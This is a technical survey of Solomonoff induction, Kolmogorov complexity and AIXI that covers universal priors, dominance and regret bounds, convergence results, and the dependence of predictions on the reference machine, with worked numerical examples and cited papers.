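# AIXI, Solomonoff Induction and Idealized Universal Agents

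## The problem of induction and the tools used to address it

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It combines the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. Ray Solomonoff developed it in the early 1960s, and Marcus Hutter extended it from prediction to action in 2000. Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's method to predict the consequences of its actions, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out either method exactly. They are idealizations that describe good prediction and good decisions if computing time were unlimited.

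The problem of induction underlies both Solomonoff induction and AIXI. People draw conclusions about what they have not observed from what they have, but deductive logic does not justify this. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces the problem from Epicurus through William of Ockham to David Hume, who asked in the eighteenth century what all conclusions from experience are founded on.

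Most people continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 with 9 because they see the odd numbers. But *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) gives the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4), which also produces 1, 3, 5, 7 but continues with 33. Multiplying the four-factor product by a suitable constant can make the fifth term any number.

### No free lunch

The same point holds well beyond number puzzles, and simple counting proves it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider an unknown function that sends each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. An observer has seen it send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and wants to predict where it sends 0. Sixteen inputs remain open, each with 19 possible outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit these observations. For each possible output, exactly 19¹⁵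 of those functions send 0 to it. In general, with n inputs, k possible outputs and m observations, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit, and they split evenly over the k answers at any unseen input. An observer who starts out treating all functions as equally likely therefore gives each answer probability 1/19 both before and after the observations. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems.

"Every number goes to itself" may be the better guess, but it is hard to say why without assuming the answer. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with remainders taken on division by 19, also fits the three observations, and it sends 0 to 9. A statistician might prefer the first function because it belongs to a small family, the 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀. But the second also belongs to a family of 361, the cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. That family looks contrived, but counting its members does not measure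 how contrived it is.

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that it is absurd to treat all data sets as equally likely in the world people live in. Nobody who has seen only black ravens thinks the next one is as likely to be white. The world is full of structure, and exploiting that structure works. This correctly describes how people and scientists reason, but as a justification it faces Hume's objection that "it has worked so far" is itself an inductive argument, a circularity that Rathmanner and Hutter discuss themselves. Ebtekar and colleagues make the circularity precise by treating each past learning problem as a single observation in one larger problem. The same counting argument then applies again, so past problems give no reason to favor one possible next function over another. Evolution does not avoid this problem either. If a population of creatures starts with all possible functions in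 equal numbers, and selection removes those that fail on inputs 4, 8 and 11, the survivors do no better than chance on the next input.

So any learner that does better than chance starts with a preference that did not come from its data, and the remaining question is which preference to build in. Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that agrees with the observations, while Ockham's razor favors the simplest. Solomonoff's proposal combines the two by keeping every program that fits the observations and giving shorter programs more weight.

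### Programs and complexity

In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple hypothetical machine that can carry out any fixed procedure a human calculator could follow. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine by reading a description of it. A Python interpreter is roughly similar, since it is one fixed program that runs any Python program a user gives it. The reference machine is the universal machine a theorist chooses for measuring program lengths. Choosing it amounts to choosing a programming language.

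Programs here are strings of bits, and they must be self-delimiting, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrates this with a code for four letters: 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. The stream 0111010110 can only be read as ADABC, and a reader can recognize each letter as soon as its last bit arrives. A run of fair coin flips starts with a particular string of length l with probability 2⁻ˡ. For a self-delimiting code, the probabilities of all the valid strings add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality); in the example they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A program of length l can therefore be given the weight 2⁻ˡ, so each additional bit halves its weight.

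The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on the reference machine U and then halts:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

A string of a million 1s has low complexity, since a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. At every length n, some string has no program shorter than itself, because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits.

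K depends on the reference machine, but only to a limited extent. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that K on U and K on V differ by at most c bits for every string x. This is because an interpreter for V can be written as a program for U. Putting that interpreter in front of any V-program gives a U-program that is longer by a fixed amount, just as any Python program can be run in LISP by adding the same Python interpreter. The theorem does not limit how large c can be. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's supposition that "reasonable" machines would agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits is negligible for a book but can dominate the complexity of a fifty-bit string.

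There is also no program that computes K. One can run all candidate programs for longer and longer and record the shortest that has printed x so far, which gives an upper estimate that never gets worse. But a shorter program may still be running and later print x. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains that there is no way to rule this out, because no general method can tell which programs will ever stop (the halting problem).

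### Mixtures, measures and loss

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing data is proportional to its earlier probability (its prior) times the probability it gave to the data. Legg uses the example of a coin that has heads on both sides, tails on both sides, or one of each, with a prior of 1/3 for each case. After four heads in a row, the double-tailed coin has probability 0, the fair coin 1/17 and the double-headed coin 16/17. A Bayesian predicts the fifth toss by averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities, rather than using only the most probable one. This gives heads a probability of 33/34. A weighted average used as a predictor in this way is called a mixture and is usually written ξ.

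The prior is difficult to choose because even equal weights depend on how one divides up the possibilities. A fair coin gets a weight of 1/3 if the hypotheses are "biased to heads", "biased to tails" and "fair", but 1/2 if they are "biased" and "fair". With infinitely many hypotheses, equal positive weights are impossible because they would add up to infinity. Solomonoff's universal prior, M, is meant to provide a single prior for all computable hypotheses. It assigns to an observed sequence the probability that the reference machine, fed random bits, outputs a sequence beginning with it.

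A hypothesis in this setting is a rule that assigns each finite string x a probability ν(x) that the whole sequence begins with x. It is a measure if the empty string gets probability 1 and the probabilities of the two continuations of any string add up to that string's own probability, ν(x) = ν(x0) + ν(x1). Programs can violate the second condition because they may stop producing output. For example, a program might print a 1 and then, with equal probability, either print nothing more or print random bits forever. Its output begins with 1 with probability 1, but with 10 and 11 with probability 1/4 each. The remaining 1/2 is the probability that the output stops after the first bit. A semimeasure allows for such losses by requiring only that ν(x) be at least ν(x0) + ν(x1) and that the empty string get at most 1.

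Rathmanner and Hutter show how to recast other learning problems as sequence prediction, so restricting attention to sequences is less limiting than it might seem. Classifying an object, for instance, becomes predicting the next item in a sequence that lists each known object followed by its label and ends with the new object.

Theorists usually score a forecaster by log loss, which is log₂(1/p) bits if the forecaster gave probability p to what then happened. The loss is large for confident mistakes and infinite when something happens that was given probability zero. It is measured in bits because it matches the length of an ideal code. In Bédard's example, eight horses have winning chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. A code that gives likely winners shorter codewords reports results in 2 bits per race on average, whereas numbering the horses takes 3. Regret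 is a method's loss minus a rival's, so a forecaster who treats all eight horses as equally likely has an expected regret of 1 bit per race against one who knows the odds.

Because no free lunch rules out a guarantee of small loss on every sequence, regret is the natural measure. In the coin example, the mixture gave four heads a probability of 17/48, a loss of about 1.5 bits, while the double-headed hypothesis had zero loss. For any sequence of tosses, however long, the mixture's regret against any of the three hypotheses never exceeds log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, because the mixture gives the sequence at least a third of the probability that each hypothesis gives it. This property, called dominance, holds for any mixture with positive weights and requires no assumptions about the coin. The guarantee is only relative, so the mixture may predict badly if all three hypotheses do.

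### Agents

Forecasting planetary motion requires only prediction, since the forecaster does not affect the planets, but a chess player must both predict the opponent and choose moves. Legg describes the general case as an exchange between an agent and an environment. In each cycle, the agent sends an action to the environment, which returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The history is the record of everything exchanged so far. A policy is a rule that maps each history to the next action, possibly with some randomness. An environment is a rule that maps the history and the latest action to probabilities for the next observation and reward.

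One of Legg's examples is a guessing game. The environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent keeps both coins if it correctly guesses how many heads will show. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, the agent can do better by keeping count of past results and learning from them.

An agent that maximizes reward needs a way to compare rewards that arrive at different times. Suppose one agent earns 0.5 in every cycle, while another explores for 90 cycles at an average of 0.1 and then earns 1 in every cycle after that. The steady agent leads by 50 to 19 after 100 cycles, but the explorer leads by 919 to 500 after 1,000. A discount settles the comparison by giving the reward rᵢ in cycle i a weight γᵢ. The value of a policy in an environment is then the expected weighted sum γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …. With the common choice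 γᵢ = αⁱ, where α is between 0 and 1, the explorer has the higher value only if α is above roughly 0.991. The theory takes the discount, and therefore the agent's patience, as an input. AIXI maximizes value using a universal mixture over environments in place of the unknown true environment.

### The research program

Solomonoff took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched artificial intelligence as a field. Hutter (2012) writes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that Solomonoff's probabilistic approach could not compete there with the logical and symbolic approach of Marvin Minsky and others, though he calls this account a caricature. Solomonoff first stated his theory of induction in a technical report for the Zator Company, which the biographical page *Ray J. Solomonoff* dates to 4 February 1960. The full version, "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference", followed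 in two parts in 1964.

Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently reached the same notion of complexity, publishing it in 1965 and 1966 respectively. According to Bédard, Solomonoff was motivated by induction, Kolmogorov by information and Chaitin by randomness. The notion became known as Kolmogorov complexity, though according to *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023), Kolmogorov also drew attention to Solomonoff's almost entirely neglected work by citing it.

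Leonid Levin, Kolmogorov's student, made the universal prior mathematically rigorous. In *The Complexity of Finite Objects*, Zvonkin and Levin (1970) studied the probabilities that arise when an arbitrary program processes random input. These probabilities are lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate them from below, but there is no way to tell how close the approximation is. Zvonkin and Levin constructed a universal member of this class and matched it to the intuitive idea of "a priori probability", but noted that it was difficult to use as a foundation for statistics because it is uncomputable. One reason to accept an uncomputable prior is that no computable measure can be universal among the computable measures. Levin (2010) gives this reason in *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, the English translation of a dissertation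 from January 1971.

For three decades the theory dealt only with prediction. In April 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined it with sequential decision theory, which already described how to act when the true probabilities are known. Hutter called the resulting agent AIξ and argued that it was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Later work, some of it by his own students, weakened this claim considerably. Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* came out in 2005. Shane Legg, who wrote his 2008 thesis under Hutter and later co-founded DeepMind, used the theory to propose a measure of machine intelligence.

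Much of the later work examined where the ideal fails. Tor Lattimore studied when an agent can learn to act optimally, and Jan Leike showed how much AIXI's behavior depends on its prior. Laurent Orseau worked on agents that their environment can modify, and Tom Everitt on agents that tamper with their own reward. In 2024 Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt gathered two decades of results in a textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The foundations remain in dispute. Ebtekar and colleagues name four authors, from McGregor in 2014 to Sterkenburg in 2026, who challenge the idea that Solomonoff induction is the "gold standard" for inductive reasoning.

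## Solomonoff's universal prior and how well it predicts

### Two definitions of the prior

The reference machine behind Solomonoff's universal prior, M, is a universal monotone machine, which reads input bits one after another and writes output bits that it can never erase. Programs for such a machine need not halt, so a short program can describe a sequence that continues forever. M(x), the probability that random input makes the machine's output begin with x, is a sum over programs:

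M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)).

The sum covers every program p that makes the machine print output starting with x. It leaves out programs that only add bits to a shorter one that already does this, since including them would count the same coin flips twice. Given x, Solomonoff's method assigns probability M(xb)/M(x) to the next bit being b.

The other definition is a mixture of hypotheses:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

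Here ν ranges over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that approximates ν from below.

The two definitions match because a universal machine uses its random bits in two stages. It first reads a self-delimiting code for some number i, then runs the i-th monotone machine on the remaining bits. If the code for i has length l, the universal machine picks machine i with probability 2⁻ˡ, so M is a weighted average over all monotone machines. Each monotone machine fed with random bits produces a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and every such semimeasure comes from some machine, so M is also an average over hypotheses. The weights can differ from 2^(−K(ν)), but this changes little, as Hutter and Muchnik (2007) explain in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*. The mixture ξ is lower semicomputable, so it is one of the hypotheses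 averaged in M, and M is at least a fixed fraction of ξ. By the same argument, ξ is at least a fixed fraction of M.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a theorem that makes this match exact, building on *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011). Under mild technical conditions, every prior defined by a universal monotone machine equals some mixture with computable weights, and every such mixture comes from some universal machine. M is therefore a family of priors, one for each reference machine, and its members can make different predictions. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes semimeasures outside this family that have the same optimality properties.

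The hypotheses include some whose output can stop, even though the aim is to predict sequences that continue. Sterkenburg explains that this wider class is used for a technical reason, which is that no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else. A program can list all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and a suitably weighted mixture of them belongs to the same class.

### A worked example

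A mixture of three hypotheses shows how the predictions change with the data. Suppose "all ones" has weight 1/4, "alternating, starting with 1" has weight 1/8 and "fair coin" has weight 1/4. The weights need not add up to 1, because the predictor divides one total by another, which cancels any common scaling factor. Each entry in the table is a hypothesis's weight times the probability it assigns to the data so far.

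| Data so far | All ones | Alternating | Fair coin | Total | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 4/5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/16 | 5/16 | 9/10 |
| 111 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/32 | 9/32 | 17/18 |
| 1111 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/64 | 17/64 | 33/34 |

The probability in each row is the next row's total divided by the current row's total. For the last row, the next total would be 1/4 + 1/128 = 33/128, and dividing by 17/64 gives 33/34.

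The first 1 fits all three hypotheses, but the probability that the next bit is 1 falls from 4/5 to 5/8, because the alternating hypothesis now predicts a 0. The second 1 rules that hypothesis out. Each further 1 halves the fair coin's entry and leaves the entry for "all ones" unchanged. The coin's entry never reaches zero, so the probability of another 1 approaches 1 but never reaches it. M works in the same way with infinitely many hypotheses.

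### Dominance and regret

A mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them. If hypothesis ν has weight w, then

ξ(x) ≥ w · ν(x) for every string x.

This is dominance in its general form. It leads directly to a bound on regret, because the log losses on successive bits add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole string:

loss of ξ − loss of ν = log₂(ν(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/w).

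In the example, the mixture gives a run of two or more ones a probability slightly above 1/4, however long the run. Its total loss therefore never exceeds 2 bits, the logarithm of 1 over the weight of "all ones".

M gives ν a weight of about 2^(−K(ν)), so its total regret against ν is at most K(ν) bits plus a constant that depends on the reference machine. If a forecasting program is 10,000 bits long, M's total loss over the whole future exceeds that program's by at most about 10,000 bits. Over a billion predictions, this averages at most about a hundred-thousandth of a bit per prediction. The proof requires no assumption about the source of the data, and Ebtekar and colleagues point out that an adversary may choose the sequence.

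A sharper bound can also be proved, which counts only the information that a rival program's code contains about the data. Suppose the program consists of a short algorithm followed by an endless supply of random bits unrelated to the data. Its complexity is infinite, so a bound of K(ν) bits is useless, but the sharper bound is still small because the code contains little information about the data. A program can therefore beat M by a large margin only if its code already contains a lot of information about the data.

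Despite the regret bound, another predictor can do better than M on a particular sequence. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* notes that a program that always predicts zeros with certainty has no loss on a sequence of zeros, while M always has some.

Sterkenburg also argues that the proof gives less support to Ockham's razor than people often claim. The proof works for any positive weights, so M is reliable because of dominance, and it is unclear what the preference for short programs adds. This is right about long-run convergence, but the weights determine how large the regret can be. By the coding theorem, no lower semicomputable choice of weights can improve on 2^(−K(ν)) by more than a constant factor across all hypotheses. The constant depends on the reference machine and can be large.

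### Bounds for data from a computable source

Low regret means that M does about as well as the best computable rival, but not that M's probabilities are close to the true ones. That further conclusion needs an assumption about the source. Suppose a computable measure μ generates the data. At each step, the expected extra log loss of using M's probabilities instead of μ's is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. By the regret bound, these divergences add up to at most K(μ) bits plus a constant, or K(μ) ln 2 in natural-logarithm units. The squared difference between the two probabilities for the next bit is at most half the divergence in those units (Pinsker's inequality). This gives the bound that Solomonoff published in 1978:

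expected sum over all n of (μ's probability of 0 − M's probability of 0)² ≤ (ln 2)/2 · K(μ) + constant.

Since (ln 2)/2 is about 0.35, M's expected total squared error on a source with a 1,000-bit description is at most about 350 over an infinite future, ignoring the constant. So on average, M's probability is off by more than 0.1 at most about 35,000 times. Because the expected total is finite, M's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1. Hutter and Muchnik also show that the total error is unlikely to exceed its bound by much. When error is measured by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, the total exceeds its bound by c or more with probability at most e^(−c/2), which is below 1 in 20,000 for c = 20.

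A deterministic source gives the actual sequence probability 1, so M's total log loss is at most K(μ) bits plus a constant. If someone always guesses the bit that M makes more likely, each wrong guess means that M assigned the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, which adds at least one bit to the loss. A sequence with a 500-bit program therefore leads to at most about 500 wrong guesses in total. The probabilities M assigns to wrong bits also sum to at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. Rathmanner and Hutter add that the probability of error at step t is below 1/t at all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

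None of these bounds limits when the errors occur. Hutter and Muchnik calculate that if a sequence has been constant up to position n, M gives a change at that position a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), which does not shrink steadily as n grows. A typical number around 10³⁰ takes about 100 bits to specify, but 10³⁰ has a much shorter description, so M gives a change there far more probability than a change at most nearby positions. The program "print ones up to position 10³⁰, then zeros" is short, and M predicts its output almost perfectly for an enormous time before making a large error. A long record of success therefore does not show that the errors are over. One would need to know K(μ) to tell how many more were possible, and even that would not show when they would come.

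Predictions usually serve decisions, and the cost of a bad decision is rarely a log loss. Hutter (2003), in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, extended the theory to any loss between 0 and 1. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, might assign a loss of 1 to getting wet, 0.2 to carrying the umbrella on a dry day and 0 otherwise. Each day they choose the action with the lowest expected loss according to the mixture. Let L be the expected total loss of a person who does the same using the true probabilities, and let D be ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true source. Hutter proved that

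extra loss from using the mixture ≤ 2D + 2√(L·D).

For M and a source of 1,000 bits, D is about 693. If the informed person loses 0.1 a day on average, they lose 100,000 over a million days, and a person using M loses at most about 18,000 more, or 18 percent. Over 100 million days, the most that M can add to the loss is under 2 percent. If the informed person's total loss stays finite, so does the loss from using M. An earlier bound by Neri Merhav and Meir Feder grew with the square root of the number of predictions, even when the informed person loses almost nothing.

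Hutter's bound holds only on average over the data that μ might produce, whereas the log-loss bound holds for each individual sequence. Hutter's bound also requires that actions do not affect what happens next, so it does not cover agents such as AIXI.

These guarantees weaken greatly for predictors that only approximate M. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers predictors whose divergence from the universal mixture, averaged over data drawn from that mixture, is at most a small number η. On a source μ, the worst of them can have a total error of about η · 2^(K(μ)), which is exponential in K(μ), while M's bound is linear. The error can be this large because data from a source with weight 2^(−K(μ)) make up only a tiny part of the average, so an approximation can predict them very badly and still count as close to M.

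### Random sequences on which predictions never settle

"With probability 1" allows exceptions, as long as their total probability is zero. An endless run of heads from a fair coin is one such exception, and nobody would expect a predictor to keep giving heads a probability of 1/2 during it. Theorists hoped that all the exceptions would, like this one, be sequences that do not look like output of the source.

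Martin-Löf randomness is the standard way to make "looks like output of the source" precise. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out. Under Levin's equivalent definition, a sequence is random for μ if M never gives its beginnings more than some fixed multiple of the probability that μ gives them. No computable predictor can outdo μ on such a sequence by more than a fixed number of bits.

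Hutter and Muchnik showed that some universal semimeasures fail to converge even on a Martin-Löf random sequence. They used a fair coin as the source and, roughly, the first random sequence in dictionary order. They constructed a semimeasure r such that, for any universal semimeasure, either its predictions or those of its half-and-half mixture with r fail to converge to 1/2 along this sequence. That mixture is also universal, so at least one universal semimeasure fails. They left open whether a better choice of universal semimeasure would avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter, in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, later proved that no universal mixture converges on all Martin-Löf random sequences.

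This failure matters little in practice because a fair coin has probability zero of producing one of the exceptional sequences. Even on those sequences, M's total log loss stays within a fixed number of bits of the coin's, since dominance limits how far M can fall behind and randomness limits how far it can get ahead. M's individual predictions keep being wrong, but their gains and losses cancel. Still, the result shows that Solomonoff's theorem does not guarantee convergence on every random-looking sequence. Hutter and Muchnik found a lower semicomputable mixture that does converge on all of them, but it includes fewer hypotheses and is no longer universal.

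### When the source is not computable

The convergence theorem requires a computable source, and it is hard to know whether nature is one. Sterkenburg calls this requirement an inductive assumption like any other and says it would need something like the thesis that all physical processes are computable. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knows, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

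The assumption can sometimes fail without much harm. Consider a coin whose probability of heads is an uncomputable number. No program describes this source exactly, so K(μ) is infinite and Solomonoff's bound guarantees nothing. But Laplace's rule, which predicts heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2), is simple and computable, and it assigns any sequence of n tosses at least 1/(n + 1) of the probability that a coin of any fixed bias assigns it. M's regret against the true coin is therefore at most log₂(n + 1) bits plus a constant, or about 20 bits plus the constant after a million tosses.

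This suggests a defense of M that avoids assumptions about nature. People can use only computable predictors, and M does nearly as well as each of them on any data. If M predicts badly, so does every method people could have used. Sterkenburg compares this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's attempt to justify induction as a method that succeeds if any method does. He objects that M is uncomputable, and so is not one of the methods people could use. He also notes that low regret is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, since a predictor in the mixture can converge to the correct bits of a sequence even when the mixture does not. The defense shows that no computable predictor can beat M by much, but not that people can predict as well as M.

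A low total loss can also hide errors on the bits that matter. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) consider sequences such as 00 11 00 00 11, in which every second bit repeats the one before it and the other bits are arbitrary. A child soon learns to predict the repeated bits. Solomonoff's theorem applies if the arbitrary bits come from coin flips, because the whole source is then computable, but not if they follow no computable law. In that case, the regret bound does not guarantee that M learns to predict the repeated bits either, because M might predict the arbitrary bits unusually well and offset that gain with errors on the repeated ones.

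Classification problems have this form when treated as sequence prediction. In handwriting recognition, for example, only the labels need to be predicted, and the rule linking images to labels may be simple even if no simple process generates the images.

Lattimore and colleagues found that the answer depends on whether M is normalized, which other results could ignore. M is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, and the rest is the probability that the sequence ends. (Some later work interprets this as the agent's death.) Solomonoff's normalized version divides each probability by their sum. Its probability for the correct bit converges to 1 at the positions fixed by any computable pattern, but without normalization, convergence can fail even at positions that just repeat the previous bit.

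The counterexample uses strings after which M gives almost all its probability to the sequence ending. To build one for a given n, we start with the empty string and run the approximation of M from below. Whenever the approximation gives the current string followed by some bit a probability above 2⁻ⁿ, we add the opposite bit to the string. The process must stop, because each addition uses up at least 2⁻ⁿ of the available probability. The two continuations of the final string then have a combined probability of at most 2^(1−n). The string itself has a much larger probability, around 2^(−K(n)) or more, because n is enough to describe it. Joining such strings together and doubling every bit gives a sequence on which unnormalized M's predictions never converge, although the probability M gives to the correct repeated bit stays above some positive constant.

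The proof for the normalized version starts with programs that violate the pattern. Stopping such a program at its first wrong bit turns it into a program that halts, like those that define K. Along any infinite sequence, the share of M contributed by halting programs tends to zero, so the influence of the wrong bits does too. For this last step, Lattimore and colleagues relied on an unpublished result they knew through private communication, and their method gave no rate of convergence.

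In October 2026, Bauwens and Kuznetsov's *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* gave rates by a different method, treating prediction as a game in which one player moves probability off the pattern and the other tries to keep enough on it. For a pattern that a program of k bits can check, the sum of the squared errors at the fixed positions is finite, at most on the order of k⁴ · 4ᵏ. The sum of the errors themselves has no such limit. For some patterns, it reaches the order of log N/(log log N)² on arbitrarily long strings of length N. M still learns the pattern when the rest of the data are arbitrary, but the guarantee is far weaker than on a fully computable sequence, where the sum of errors is at most about k ln 2. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether the exponential dependence on k is necessary.

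Classification has much better bounds. If a k-bit program computes each label from its input within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of squared errors on the labels is at most on the order of k³ (log k)⁴, however the inputs arise. One example is telling black-and-white films from color films. The rule is simple, but any realistic probability distribution over films would be extremely complex, so Solomonoff's original bound would be too large to be useful. The new bound depends on the complexity of the rule, not the films, although the time limit affects the constant.

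Even here, the plain sum of errors can grow without limit, including when the correct label is always 0. Bauwens and Kuznetsov point out that the sum stays finite for a variant of M called online algorithmic probability, which takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. Researchers already use this variant in reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions are inputs that its model of the environment does not have to predict.

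## How predictions depend on the choice of reference machine

Every bound on M's errors contains a constant that depends on the reference machine, and the theory doesn't limit how large that constant can be. Even a constant of 1,000 bits can allow many prediction errors.

We can build a new machine V from an ordinary universal machine U. V reads its input in blocks of ten bits. If the first block contains a 0, V prints 1,000 ones and then zeros forever. If the first block is all ones, V reads a second block, and if that block contains a 0, it prints 1,001 ones and then zeros forever. This continues for up to 100 blocks, with the zeros starting one place later each time. After 100 blocks of ones, V runs the rest of the input as a program for U. V is universal because it can run any program for U that has 1,000 ones in front of it, and those ones serve as its interpreter for U.

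Suppose someone uses V's prior to predict a sequence of all ones. They do very well for the first 1,000 bits. They then assign a probability of at least 1,023/1,024 to a 0, because all but one of the 1,024 possible first blocks lead to a switch at that point. The next bit is a 1, which rules those programs out, but the second block now makes a 0 equally likely one place later. They make 100 confident mistakes in a row this way, each adding at least 10 bits to their log loss. After that, only programs for U are left, so their predictions match those of someone who used U all along.

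The extra loss is exactly 1,000 bits, which by dominance is the most it could be with a 1,000-bit interpreter. Averaged over a million predictions, that is a thousandth of a bit each. The low average doesn't help an agent that had to act on the prediction of the 1,001st bit, and the agent might never recover. A million-bit interpreter would allow 100,000 such mistakes.

Choosing other built-in hypotheses can produce almost any prediction after any given finite sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues cite Leike and Hutter's result that universal priors can distribute their probability arbitrarily over the sequences of any fixed length.

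Sterkenburg points out that the order of the choices matters. If one fixes two machines and then lets a sequence grow, the difference between its complexity per bit on the two machines shrinks to zero. But if the sequence is fixed first, as it is for anyone reasoning from finite data, one can pick machines on which its complexities differ by any amount. Even with unlimited data, any two of these predictors keep disagreeing on some sequences, although a computable source has probability zero of producing one.

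### The search for a natural machine

A rule allowing only natural machines might exclude V, which looks contrived, but it is hard to define "natural" without already assuming a preferred machine. Müller tried to do so in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* by asking how easily machines emulate one another.

Müller's example starts with a string s of a million coin flips. A bad machine prints s when its input is 0, and when its input starts with 1, it runs an ordinary machine on the rest. The bad machine gives s a probability above 1/2, while the ordinary machine gives it about 2^(−1,000,000). The bad machine needs only one extra bit to emulate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs the whole of s to emulate the bad one. Müller hoped that unnatural machines would be hard to emulate in general.

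He turned this idea into a random walk. After reading one bit, a universal machine behaves like some other machine, so feeding it random bits moves the walk from machine to machine. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one. If the walk spent a stable long-run share of its time at each machine, that share would measure how natural the machine is. Averaging the machines' priors, weighted by these shares, would then give a single prior that favors no machine.

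Müller proved that no such shares exist. He constructed an infinite chain of universal machines in which each emulates the next with a probability that rises quickly toward 1. A walk that enters the chain may move along it forever without settling down. He compares this to a computer virus because each machine in the chain mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

Some smaller sets of machines have stable shares, but someone has to choose the set. Suppose we swap s with a string of a million ones in the outputs of every machine in such a set. The machines emulate each other exactly as before, so the new set is as good as the old one, but s is now simple and the string of ones is complex. Müller argues that every attempt to remove machine dependence will face this ambiguity, because the mathematics does not determine which string stands for which object. His argument is convincing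 for methods based only on how machines compute, but it leaves open whether physics could single out a machine, an option that Ebtekar and colleagues mention.

Another approach is to average over machines without looking for the correct weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, from August 2026, takes a weighted average of the priors of all universal machines:

P(x) = Σ H(U) · M_U(x).

Here M_U is the universal prior of machine U, and the hyperprior H gives that machine weight H(U). An average of mixtures is also a mixture, so P is the ordinary universal prior of some machine. Every ordinary universal prior also equals such an average, because H can put nearly all its weight on one machine. The choice of H is therefore as unconstrained as the choice of U.

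Averaging over reference machines does help when the data consist of many separate sequences, such as documents. Each document multiplies a machine's weight by the probability that the machine gave to that document. If two machines start with equal weights and one gives every document eight times the probability that the other does, its weight is about a billion times larger after ten documents. Experience can thus correct a bad initial choice. The average's total loss over the whole data set exceeds that of any machine U by at most log₂(1/H(U)) bits, where H(U) is U's initial weight. For a weight of 1/1,024, this is 10 bits. Ordinary Solomonoff induction would have to treat the documents as one long sequence, and might learn from their accidental order.

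### Does the theory support Ockham's razor?

Since a machine's prior is a mixture, choosing a machine amounts to choosing weights for the hypotheses. Wood and colleagues show how to build a machine from any suitable weights. Suppose a hypothesis is to have weight 3/8, which is 1/4 + 1/8. The machine reserves one two-bit codeword and one three-bit codeword for it, and runs the hypothesis after reading either. Doing this for every hypothesis gives a universal machine whose prior is exactly the desired mixture. So someone can give even a bizarre hypothesis a weight of 3/8, and it will then have a two-bit code on that machine.

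Sterkenburg extended this equivalence in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015). M's definition uses fair coin flips as input, which is why each additional bit halves a program's weight. If the coin instead landed on 1 nine times out of ten, a string of ten ones would have a weight of about 0.35 and a string of ten zeros a weight of one in ten billion, although both are equally long. Sterkenburg proved that the family of priors, taken over all universal machines that suit the input, is the same for any computable input distribution that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. He calls this result, together with the match between machines and mixtures, the representation theorem.

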